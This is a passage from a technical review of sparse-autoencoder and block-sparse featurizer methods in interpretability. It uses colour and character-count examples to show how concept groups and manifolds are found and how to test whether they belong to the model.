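The individual directions inside a block have no meaning of their own. Rotating both directions by 30° within their plane and adjusting the coordinates to match leaves the reconstruction and the norm unchanged, so nothing in training aligns the first coordinate with red. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues apply PCA to its contributions over many inputs and use the resulting axes. The norm indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position along these axes indicates which value it has.

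The norm can be misleading for colour. If pale colours lie near the centre of the hue plane, the block's norm is close to zero on a grey token. The block may then stay off even though the model represents a colour.

The three variants of the BSF differ in how they compute and select the coordinates:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ strongest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF also keeps the $k$ strongest blocks, but it uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, apart from one learned scaling factor. The directions within a block have length 1 and are at right angles.
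- The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed $k$. It adds a penalty on the sum of the block norms to the loss, and it shrinks each block by the rule

$$z_g\;\to\;\max\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert},\,0\Big)\,z_g$$

With $\theta=0.5$, a colour block of norm 2 shrinks to 1.5 without changing its hue, and a block of norm 0.4 switches off.

### Eight hue features or one block

For example, hues might lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. An SAE covers the circle with eight evenly spaced features, only one of which may be active at a time, while a BSF covers it with one block of two directions.

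The SAE and the block each use one active unit per token. The SAE stores eight encoder rows and eight decoder directions, for a total of 65,536 numbers, while the block stores 16,384. The SAE describes a colour by one of the eight features and its strength, while the block uses two coordinates.

The SAE reconstructs a hue exactly only if it lies on one of the eight directions. The error is largest, at 0.38, for a hue 22.5° from the nearest direction. The squared error is then 15% of the squared length, compared with an average of 5% over all hues. Allowing two active features would remove the error, because every hue is a positive combination of the two directions nearest to it, but each token would then use two units.

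To reconstruct points on a unit circle with one active feature at a time, an SAE needs 32 features to keep the error below 0.1 and 315 to keep it below 0.01. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result. If a feature fills $d$ dimensions and an SAE may use only $k<d$ directions at once, the number of directions needed for an error $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For a sphere and one active direction, the number grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$.

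The comparison reverses if the eight colours are separate values at the corners of a simplex. The eight features then reconstruct every colour exactly. The colours vary equally in seven dimensions, so a block of two directions misses five sevenths of the variation.

| | Eight features, one active | One block of two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Active units per token | 1 | 1 |
| Stored numbers | 65,536 | 16,384 |
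| Average error on a circle | 5% | 0 |
| Average error on a simplex | 0 | 71% |

A block of seven directions would represent the simplex without error, but it would store almost as much as the eight features, and a researcher would still have to find the eight colours inside it. If all hues share a "colour" component, the simplex and the circle each need one more dimension, so the circle needs a block of three.

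### A penalty that adapts the number of dimensions

Since the right number of dimensions depends on the concept, Dalili and Mahdavi let training reduce it. Their design, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), selects blocks by norm, as the Vanilla BSF does, and adds a penalty for each block:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$$

The matrix $E_g$ turns an activation into the block's coordinates, and $D_g$ turns those coordinates into the block's contribution. The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of their product, which measure how strongly the block passes on each direction. If the activations have mean squared value $m$ along a direction, the best singular value is $1-\lambda/(2m)$, or zero if that is negative. Directions the concept hardly uses therefore get a singular value of zero.

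On the hue circle, $m$ is ½ for each of the two dimensions and zero for all others. With $\lambda=0.1$, a block with six directions has two singular values of 0.9, and the rest are zero. The block recovers the correct plane but makes every colour 10% too weak.

The penalty also discourages splitting the circle between blocks. With one block, the average loss in this example is 0.19. If two blocks each covered two opposite quarters of the circle, both would need two directions, and their loss would be at least 0.33.

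Dalili and Mahdavi turn this argument into a guarantee. At every global minimum of the loss, a single block handles almost every value of the feature and spans exactly its subspace. The proof makes strong assumptions:

- Only one feature is present, and there is no noise.
- Its values are spread evenly over a full circle or sphere.
- Each block has at least as many directions as the feature has dimensions, and only one block may be active.
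- The penalty weight is positive but below the feature's mean squared value along each dimension, which is ½ for the hue circle.

The guarantee does not cover an activation that combines a colour with a shape and a grammatical role, and it does not show that training reaches a global minimum. Eight separate colour words also violate the assumption of an even spread.

In experiments with known subspaces, the penalty worked only partly. It reduced the effective number of dimensions from 7.1 to 4.2 in blocks matched to one-dimensional features, still far above the true value of 1. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features kept 7.9 effective dimensions.

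### Recovery of known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested their BSFs on artificial data made by summing points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. For each shape, they picked the one unit whose firing best predicted its presence and measured the share of the shape's variation that this unit reconstructed ($R^2$). The three BSF variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

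Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because a single direction can't reconstruct a circle even when several SAE features together reconstruct it very well. The independent study *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) therefore also grouped the SAE's features after training by their firing statistics. Its data had 128 features in 128 dimensions, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each sample. The block-sparse featurizer (BSF) was Grassmannian, with 256 blocks of three directions.

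| Method | $R^2$, features fire independently | $R^2$, firing is correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped afterwards by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Training with blocks works better than grouping single features afterwards, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparison with ungrouped features suggests. The advantage grows when concepts tend to occur together, because the grouping method may then merge them. The BSF also had favourable conditions, with twice as many blocks as features, a $k$ equal to the true number of features in each sample, and blocks as large as the largest shape.

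### Blocks in vision models

In a real network, the closest counterpart to a hue circle is the orientation of a curve, which also returns to its starting point. Earlier work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, found neurons that each respond to curves of certain orientations, and SAE features that cover the orientations in finer steps. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block that responded to all orientations.

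The curve was more complicated than a circle. A loop that went round once per full turn of the curve accounted for 59% of the block's variance, and loops that went round twice and three times accounted for another 18% and 12%. A block of two directions would therefore have missed at least two fifths of the variance.

In DINOv3, a newer version of the image encoder DINOv2, the norm of one block followed the brightness of sunlight in rendered scenes for twelve objects and at every sun height tested. Another block tracked shadows. Moving activations within a block also changed the pictures produced by SDXL, an image generator, but the evidence for this consists of examples.

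Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language less well, because they expect some concepts to be hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time. Separate subspaces describe none of these properties.

### Blocks in language models

SASA's results on language models are more encouraging than that suspicion implies. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 300 million tokens from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Every dictionary had 24,576 directions, with a target of 120 active per token. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token. The table compares SASA with the best of the three SAEs on each measure.

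| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality that remains with reconstructed activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First letters fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score for how well a written description predicts activity | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The ten families included colours, weekdays, months and animals. To identify which member of a family was present, the researchers trained a classifier on the activations of the units that best detected that family, using either one SASA block or up to six SAE features. The six-feature limit favours blocks, since an SAE with a separate feature for each of eight colours could use only six of them.

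The absorption result for families also depends on block size. With blocks of two directions instead of six, average absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate. The lower score for written descriptions is a real drawback, because a block that covers many values is harder to summarise in a sentence. In GPT-2, for example, one block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region.

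In Mistral 7B, a single block represented the months in calendar order around a ring. Removing its subspace from the activation lowered the total probability of month names in suitable sentences from 86% to 41%. Adding a vector from the block to other prompts raised this probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors raised it to at most 8%. The block is therefore useful for steering, but it does not contain everything about months. Eight blocks responded to month names, and the two strongest accounted for 67% of their combined activation.

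### Split concepts and shared blocks

Blocks do not eliminate feature splitting. In the artificial data of Jerpelea and Ananthram, a feature needed one block in some training runs and two in others, and in some runs even eight blocks did not reach an $R^2$ above 0.8. Yet each feature fit in a single block in at least one of ten runs. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and activating more of them made it worse. With eight active blocks instead of four, no feature fit in a single block.

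The two blocks usually covered different dimensions of the same feature rather than different regions. For a hue circle with a shared component, one block might represent the contrast between red and cyan while the other represented the remaining dimensions. The two blocks' subspaces grew more similar early in training, then moved apart until they were almost at right angles. The researchers don't fully understand why.

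Their remedy, a new selection rule called Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one already accepted. If a pair's overlap later exceeds a higher threshold, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. They report no test of the rule on a real model. In DINOv3 and CLIP, where they used ordinary BSFs, most features were split, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

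The opposite failure occurs when unrelated concepts share a block. Features that are straight lines need only one dimension each, so three of them can fit in a three-dimensional block. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed such cases. The block's norm then no longer indicates a single concept, and "red", "Tuesday" and "HTTP request" could all activate the same block. They saw a related problem when they trained one set of blocks on two models at once, where a block often combined a feature found only in one model with a different feature found only in the other.

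The two indices of Engels and colleagues can help detect such blocks. If the three features fire independently, the separability index is close to 0. If they fire one at a time and equally often, two thirds of the points have no component along a given feature's direction, which gives a mixture index of about 0.67. But three colours represented along separate directions would give the same mixture index, so someone still has to check whether the features in the block belong together.

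### Robot models and labelled objects

Later tests give mixed results on how much blocks improve on single features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares BSFs and SAEs in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one test, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited the activation at the object's name so that the robot would choose another object. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 trials with the BSF and 75.0% with the SAE.

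The BSF needed slightly fewer units on average, 2.3 blocks compared with 2.5 features for the SAE. But each block had three coordinates, so the edit changed about seven numbers instead of two or three. When the researchers edited image tokens, the SAE did better on new scenes. It reproduced 97.3% of the effect of replacing the full activations, compared with 84.6% for the BSF, though it used 36 features to the BSF's 20 blocks.

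Labelled data can also influence what each block represents. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) started from the Vanilla BSF and guided its blocks with outlines of objects in photographs. They initialised one block for each object category, then rewarded blocks for firing on the right object and for reconstructing its difference from the background. To measure coherence, they showed AI models pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block and asked whether the regions shared a specific meaning.

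With 75 blocks trained on DINOv3 activations, GGF scored 93.4% and the Vanilla BSF scored 59.9%. A Vanilla BSF trained with GGF's object losses, but without its special initialisation and adaptive loss weights, scored 67.9%. Because 75 blocks is so few for a whole image encoder, some mixing of concepts is likely, and the 59.9% may not apply to larger dictionaries.

In a larger comparison with 4,096 blocks, GGF's best block for each object reconstructed 42.8% of the object's difference from the background, compared with 21.4% for the Vanilla BSF. GGF reconstructed less of the overall variance, 76.9% compared with 80.4%. Most of the gain on objects came from the object losses. With 1,024 blocks, GGF was only 0.7 percentage points ahead of a Vanilla BSF trained with the same losses, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

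Chang and Krutsylo also withheld some categories from the guidance. With one block per withheld category, GGF detected 66% of the images containing that category, compared with 59% for the Vanilla BSF with object losses, both at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The two were nearly equal at locating these objects within an image. Guidance may make blocks more useful, but the grouping for labelled categories comes partly from the labels, so it is weak evidence of how the model itself organises concepts.

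### Choosing the block size

Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so reconstruction quality cannot determine the right block size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary.

Blocks save bits mainly because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 64 active features out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. If the same directions are grouped into blocks of four, choosing 16 out of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. Larger blocks save more bits on labels but need bits for coordinates that may not be useful. For DINOv3, the total number of bits was lowest with blocks of two to four directions.

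A second check is how many dimensions the blocks use. The stable rank is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction, so an evenly filled circle has a stable rank of 2. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 directions. In one of the robot models, it reached about 5.3.

The stable rank can underestimate the number of dimensions a concept needs. For example, the three loops in the curve block occupy six dimensions, but if they are round, the block's stable rank is at most 3.4. The average also hides differences between concepts, such as the difference between a plain hue circle and a simplex of eight colours.

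Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to mix block sizes in one dictionary, but all four of their methods for selecting among blocks of one, two and three directions failed. Large blocks tended to have larger norms and were selected too often. Correcting for size favoured small blocks instead. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower loss, but features stayed in the blocks that first represented them.

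For now, a sensible approach is to train a few dictionaries with different fixed block sizes and compare how they represent the concept of interest. If colours spread over several blocks at size 2 but share one block at size 4, size 2 was probably too small. If the larger block also responds to fabrics or weekdays, it has room for unrelated concepts. SASA's penalty can reduce unused dimensions, but it cannot enlarge a block.

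### Penalties for exclusive sparsity

Another way to add group structure is to keep single features as the basic unit and penalise certain combinations of activations. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) uses such a penalty, called "exclusive sparsity", to try to confine each SAE feature to one region of an image. The regions are based on the model's attention and the distance between image patches. Despite its name, the penalty is not meant to stop features such as "red" and "blue" from firing together.

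Let $s_{gj}$ be the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$, computed as the norm of its activations over the patches there. With $N$ features and $G$ regions, the two penalties are

$$L_{\text{exclusive}}=\frac1N\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_{gj}\Big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{group}}=\frac1G\sum_g\sum_j s_{gj}$$

Ignoring constant factors, a feature with strength 1 in two regions has an exclusive penalty of $(1+1)^2=4$, while two features that each fire at strength 1 in a different region have a total penalty of 2. The group penalty favors features that cover a whole region. One feature active at strength 1 on nine patches has a penalty of $\sqrt9=3$, while nine features that are each active at strength 1 on one patch have a total penalty of 9.

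Neither penalty separates the values of a concept. If "red" and "blue" both fire in the same region, their exclusive penalty is 2, the same as if they fired in different regions. The exclusive penalty can even discourage a good colour feature. In a picture with two red balls in separate regions, the penalty is higher for a single "red" feature that fires on both balls than for two features that each fire on one.

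Liao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. The same procedure produced the regions for both training and this test, so the result mainly confirms that the penalties worked as designed.

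Making colour features mutually exclusive would require a penalty on their combined activation on each token, such as $\big(\sum_{j\in\text{colours}} f_j(x)\big)^2$. If "red" and "blue" each fire once at strength 1, the total penalty is 4 when they fire on the same token and 2 when they fire on separate tokens. But a researcher would have to know before training which features are colours. As with the H-SAE, the resulting exclusion would not be evidence about the model.

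## Testing whether a group belongs to the model

A group of features can come from the language model, from the text in which a researcher looked for it, or from the SAE. Five checks help to separate these sources, starting with the cheapest:

1. Measure the group again on new text. If the pattern disappears, it belonged to the original sample.
2. Shuffle the activations so that every feature keeps its firing rate, then repeat the search. If the search finds equally good groups, firing rates and the search method are enough to explain the original ones.
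3. Train an SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the same group appears, it does not depend on anything the model has learned.
4. Train more SAEs on the real model, with other widths and other seeds (the numbers that determine an SAE's random starting weights). If the group appears in only one of them, that training run probably created it.
5. Swap one member of the group for another inside the model. If the output does not change accordingly, the model may represent the group without using it.

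### New text and shuffled activations

The new text should include other kinds of writing, because a hierarchy can hold in one kind of text and fail in another, as Dorrell's tests on French Wikipedia showed. The researcher should also fix the group's members and the activation thresholds beforehand, because adjusting them on the new text would make that text part of the search.

The simplest shuffle reorders each feature's activations across tokens, separately for every feature. This keeps the firing rates and strengths but removes every relation between features. Real data will nearly always differ from such a shuffle, because topics alone make some features fire in the same passages. Two stricter shuffles preserve more of the data:

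- Reordering activations only within each passage keeps the topics. A group must then show more than a tendency to occur in the same documents.
- Exchanging activations in pairs keeps the number of active features on each token. Suppose that, of two tokens, "red" fires only on the first and "paint" only on the second. Exchanging them leaves both firing rates and both token totals unchanged. This suits TopK SAEs, whose fixed budget creates some exclusion by itself.

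None of these shuffles accounts for the trivial exclusion between single-token features, such as "red" and "Tuesday".

A control run on shuffled activations has to repeat the whole search. In a search that produces 1,000 clusters, about ten will score above 99% of shuffled clusters by chance, so the best real cluster has to be compared with the best shuffled one. Shuffling activations has no effect on clusters of decoder directions, so a suitable control for those is a same-sized set of randomly chosen features.

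### A model that has learned nothing

A randomly initialised model still receives real text, even though it has not learned that red and blue are colours. Each word has its own random vector, so an SAE can learn separate, mutually exclusive features for "red" and "blue". Attention also mixes the vectors of earlier words into each token's activations, which therefore contain some information about the topic.

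Exclusion and shared topics can therefore appear without any learning. If they appear in the random model, they no longer count as evidence for a colour group, though the group may still be real. A direction shared by all colour words should be much weaker in the random model, since it could come only from the similar words around them. Finding the colours ordered by hue would be even more surprising. If the shared direction and the hue order are both as strong in the random model as in the trained one, they probably come from the text or the SAE.

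The comparison requires the same text, SAE design and dictionary width for both models. A useful variation keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the later layers, which tests whether those layers add anything to what the word vectors already contain.

### How far features agree across runs

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs starts with matching their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity. They do this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

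*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion but varies the amount of training data instead of the seed. It compares each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

| Model and SAE | Difference between the runs | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, 32,768 features | Seed | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | Seed | 30% |
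| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 47% |

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160m, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Agreement between SAEs fell with wider dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

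SAEs that reconstruct activations about equally well can still learn different features. In experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference SAE but shared fewer than half of its features. A weak match can also pair features with different meanings. One feature for medical words was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with a cosine of around 0.5. Two of the three matched pairs they describe occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree even less.

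*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize agreement across runs, gives a more optimistic figure. It reports an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs trained on language models. This is compatible with the lower percentages, because an average does not determine how many pairs pass a threshold. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average is 0.80 but only half count as shared.

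Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more reliable than standard ones, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. On artificial data with 16 features, a TopK SAE's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. However, the TopK SAE had the right number of features and the right $k$, and nobody knows these values for a real model.

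Their theoretical guarantee of a unique dictionary is similarly hard to apply. It assumes exact reconstruction and training data that include a special set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ sparse codes, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active. For 4,096 features with 40 active, that is more than $10^{190}$ codes. The artificial test succeeded with far fewer examples than the formula requires, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

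Even when two SAEs have similar decoder directions, they may activate different features on the same token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m with 4,096 features, 40 of them active per token. Matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the features active in at least one SAE, only 39.8% were active in both, which means the SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active features.

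Features with overlapping directions can describe the same activation in several ways. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features. In Pythia, allowing negative activations raised the number of matching features to about 31 of 40. Exclusion and coverage depend on firing patterns, so researchers have to measure them again in every new SAE, even if the decoder directions look familiar.

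Public SAEs may not provide an independent test. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, was initialized with the same random seed.

### The same group with different members

Two SAEs can learn the same group without sharing any of its features. Suppose hues lie evenly on a circle and one SAE covers it with three features, centred on red, green and blue. Another SAE could reconstruct the circle equally well with features centred on yellow, cyan and magenta. Each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so none of them counts as shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

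With eight features, the opposite problem arises. The largest possible shift is 22.5°, which gives a cosine of 0.92, so all eight features count as shared. But the boundaries between them have moved by half a feature's width, and "red" in one SAE may cover much of "orange" in the other.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The features learned for the plane still spanned similar subspaces in different runs. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of the same work, unstable features in trained language models also cluster in reproducible subspaces but contribute little to reconstruction, so a stable subspace can still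 be unimportant to the model.

To compare groups instead of single features, one can measure how far their subspaces overlap. Let $U$ and $V$ each contain $p$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace of one group. Then

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{p}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $p/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. For two random planes in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.0005, so even a moderate overlap is far above chance.

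If the eight colours are separate values at the corners of a simplex, the same members should also reappear in each run, because shifted directions would reconstruct the colours less accurately. If the members differ between runs, that is evidence against a categorical variable but not against a circle.

### Swapping one member for another

The most direct swap removes the contribution of one feature and adds a typical contribution of another:

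$$x'=x-f_{\text{red}}(x)\,d_{\text{red}}+\bar f_{\text{blue}}\,d_{\text{blue}}$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{blue}}$ is the average activation of "blue" when it fires. An alternative uses the average activation vectors $\mu$ for red and blue tokens:

$$x'=x-\mu_{\text{red}}+\mu_{\text{blue}}$$

This version also includes whatever the SAE missed. If it works and swapping the features doesn't, the model uses the concept but the features represent it poorly.

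If swapping "red" for "blue" just makes the model write "blue", that is weak evidence for a group, since swapping "red" for "Tuesday" might make it write "Tuesday". A better test requires the model to use the colour in a further step, such as naming the colour made by mixing red and yellow paint. If swapping "red" for "blue" changes the answer from orange to green, later layers use the two features in the same role. The experiments on days and months by Engels and colleagues have this form. A change of the same length in a random direction serves as a control.

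### Belief geometries in Gemma 2 9B

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applied several of these checks to groups found without labels. The study builds on earlier work with small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. For example, a machine might switch between three settings and print symbols that depend on the current setting. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each setting. The transformers represented these probabilities as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each setting. Levinson searched for simplices like this triangle in Gemma 2 9B, using a public SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20.

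The search began with k-subspace clustering of the decoder directions, which resembles k-means but gives each cluster a subspace instead of a central point. The method assigns each direction to the closest subspace, refits each subspace to its members, and repeats. Levinson ran it with 512 and with 768 clusters and kept the clusters with an estimated dimension of at least three.

For each of these clusters, Levinson rebuilt the activations from its features alone and fitted a simplex with AANet. This small neural network describes every point by weights on $K$ corners:

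$$w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K=1,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The weights are called barycentric coordinates. A point at a corner has one weight of 1, and a point in the middle of a triangle has three weights of one third. Levinson tried two to seven corners and looked for the number beyond which the error stopped falling sharply. This produced 13 candidates with 4 to 26 features each. Eleven of the candidates had three corners and two had four.

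The positive control for the search was a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. The method recovered all five, explaining between 31% and 89% of the variation in each. For the negative control, Levinson divided Gemma's features into random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. Three random groups passed the geometric screening, which suggests that about three of the 13 candidates could also have passed by chance. The comparison is imperfect because these three groups had 17, 47 and 51 features, and the last two were much larger than any candidate.

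Levinson's main test was whether the barycentric coordinates predict the model's output better than any single feature in the group. Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most and fitted a linear prediction of each one's log-probability. Three candidates passed on examples near the corners, and four passed on examples from the interior. Two of these passed both tests, so five of the 13 candidates passed at least one. The results table shows no control passing either test, but according to its caption, one passed the interior test.

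This test only partly achieves its aim of excluding groups whose features merely tile a region. Suppose a word's log-probability is high at one corner, medium at the second and low at the third, in equal steps. If the corners are equally common, the best single feature explains 75% of the variation, because it cannot separate the other two corners. The coordinates explain all of it, even if the model never represents a mixture. A fairer test would compare the coordinates with two features together. The reported p-values, some below $10^{-15}$, are also calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, although their predictions come from the same examples.

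To test steering, Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had a language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. Eight candidates had descriptions reliable enough for this test. They scored between 0.118 and 0.419, while the three random control groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. Only one candidate scored higher than every control. If candidates and controls were equally easy to steer, a candidate would still have the top score 73% of the time.

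The top candidate, a group of six features, was also one of the five survivors. Its corners seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. Levinson treats this agreement between prediction and steering as the strongest functional evidence in the study. But the other four survivors did not qualify for steering, so this was the only survivor on which the two tests could agree. The second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text, and inside the triangle the coordinates predicted worse than a single feature did.

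Levinson calls the results preliminary and asks for datasets in which the hidden variable is known. Real groups do better than random ones on the predictive test, but not in the steering results. The real-model results also come from a single SAE, so it is unknown whether the five groups would reappear with another seed.

### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A much stronger test is possible when the variable is known. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and therefore knew the correct count at every token.

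In a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, ten features responded smoothly to the character count, each within its own range. Together they tiled the counts, with overlap between neighbours. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. At most counts, two features were active, and the ranges became wider at higher counts.

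The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. Activations rebuilt from just the ten features closely followed this curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

Along the curve, the decoder directions of neighbouring features had positive cosines, those of more distant features had negative ones, and those of features still further apart had positive ones again. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern arises when many positions along a long curve must stay distinguishable in only a few dimensions. They cite earlier work in which colours ordered by hue formed a similarly rippled loop, so cosines that rise again between distant features are no reason to reject a colour group.

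The researchers used two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. In one, they removed the curve's subspace from an early layer and compared the effect with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the curve's subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break.

The other intervention swapped one count for another. In a text wrapped at 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

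$$x'=x-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

They did this for the last two tokens in three early layers, adjusting the count for the earlier token. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Some attention heads find the start of the line by attending to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the characters "@@" instead. The researchers therefore predicted that inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text would draw these heads away from the line break and make the model worse at predicting the next one, and it did. They inserted 180 different pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that strongly disrupted the model's prediction were mostly related to code, and they tended to affect the same heads.

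Gurnee and colleagues also found features with very similar ranges in three dictionaries of different sizes. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling, because counts cannot go below zero. A circle of hues has no such starting point, so its features may shift more between runs. Some features did split, so that the same count had separate features in long lines and near the end of a line. Outside Anthropic, the web article *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE features with similar hill-shaped responses to position in open models, though automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting.

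The interventions are more direct evidence for the subspace than for the ten features, because the researchers changed averages of the model's activations, not the features themselves. The features' link to the result depends on how closely they reproduce the curve. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that other features may overlap with a subspace. This is less of a problem for character counts, which the model represents on almost every token. Colour is much rarer, so removing a colour subspace could damage unrelated concepts.

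### The checks applied to a colour group

Suppose a search of Llama-3.1-8B returns the eight colour features as a group. Bhalla and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that the model uses a colour manifold, but it does not show that these eight features represent it. The table lists results that would count against the group.

| Check | Result that would count against the group |
|---|---|
| New text | In a million tokens of new passages about paint and clothing, "red" and "blue" each fire on 10,000 tokens and fire together about 100 times, as chance predicts |
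| Shuffled activations | The search finds equally strong groups of about eight features |
| Random model | Colour features share a direction and follow the order of hues as strongly as in the trained model |
| Other seeds | The colour subspaces of different SAEs overlap no more than those of randomly chosen features |
| Wider dictionary | The additional features divide colour tokens without regard to hue |
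| Swap | Replacing "red" with "blue" does not change the paint answer from orange to green, or a random change of the same length does so as often |

A failed swap is informative only if two controls succeed. First, the model must give the right answer when the prompt says "blue" instead of "red". GPT-2, for example, could not answer questions about weekdays, so a failed swap of its weekday features would be uninformative. The researcher should then replace the whole activation at the colour word with one from a "blue" prompt, to confirm that the chosen layer still affects the answer. If both controls produce "green" but swapping the group's features does not, the model is using colour information that the proposed group does not contain.

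## What feature groups would say about how models represent concepts

A colour group could pass all of these checks and still leave open what the model's basic unit is. Researchers have given four main answers:

- Concepts are independent directions, and groups only mirror which concepts occur together in the data.
- The unit is a variable, such as colour, that takes one of several values.
- The unit is a manifold, and SAE features are pieces of it.
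- There is no privileged unit, because the features a researcher finds depend on the dictionary.

The answers predict different geometries for the eight colours, and they affect how a researcher should label features, steer a model and draw its circuits.

### Independent directions in correlated data

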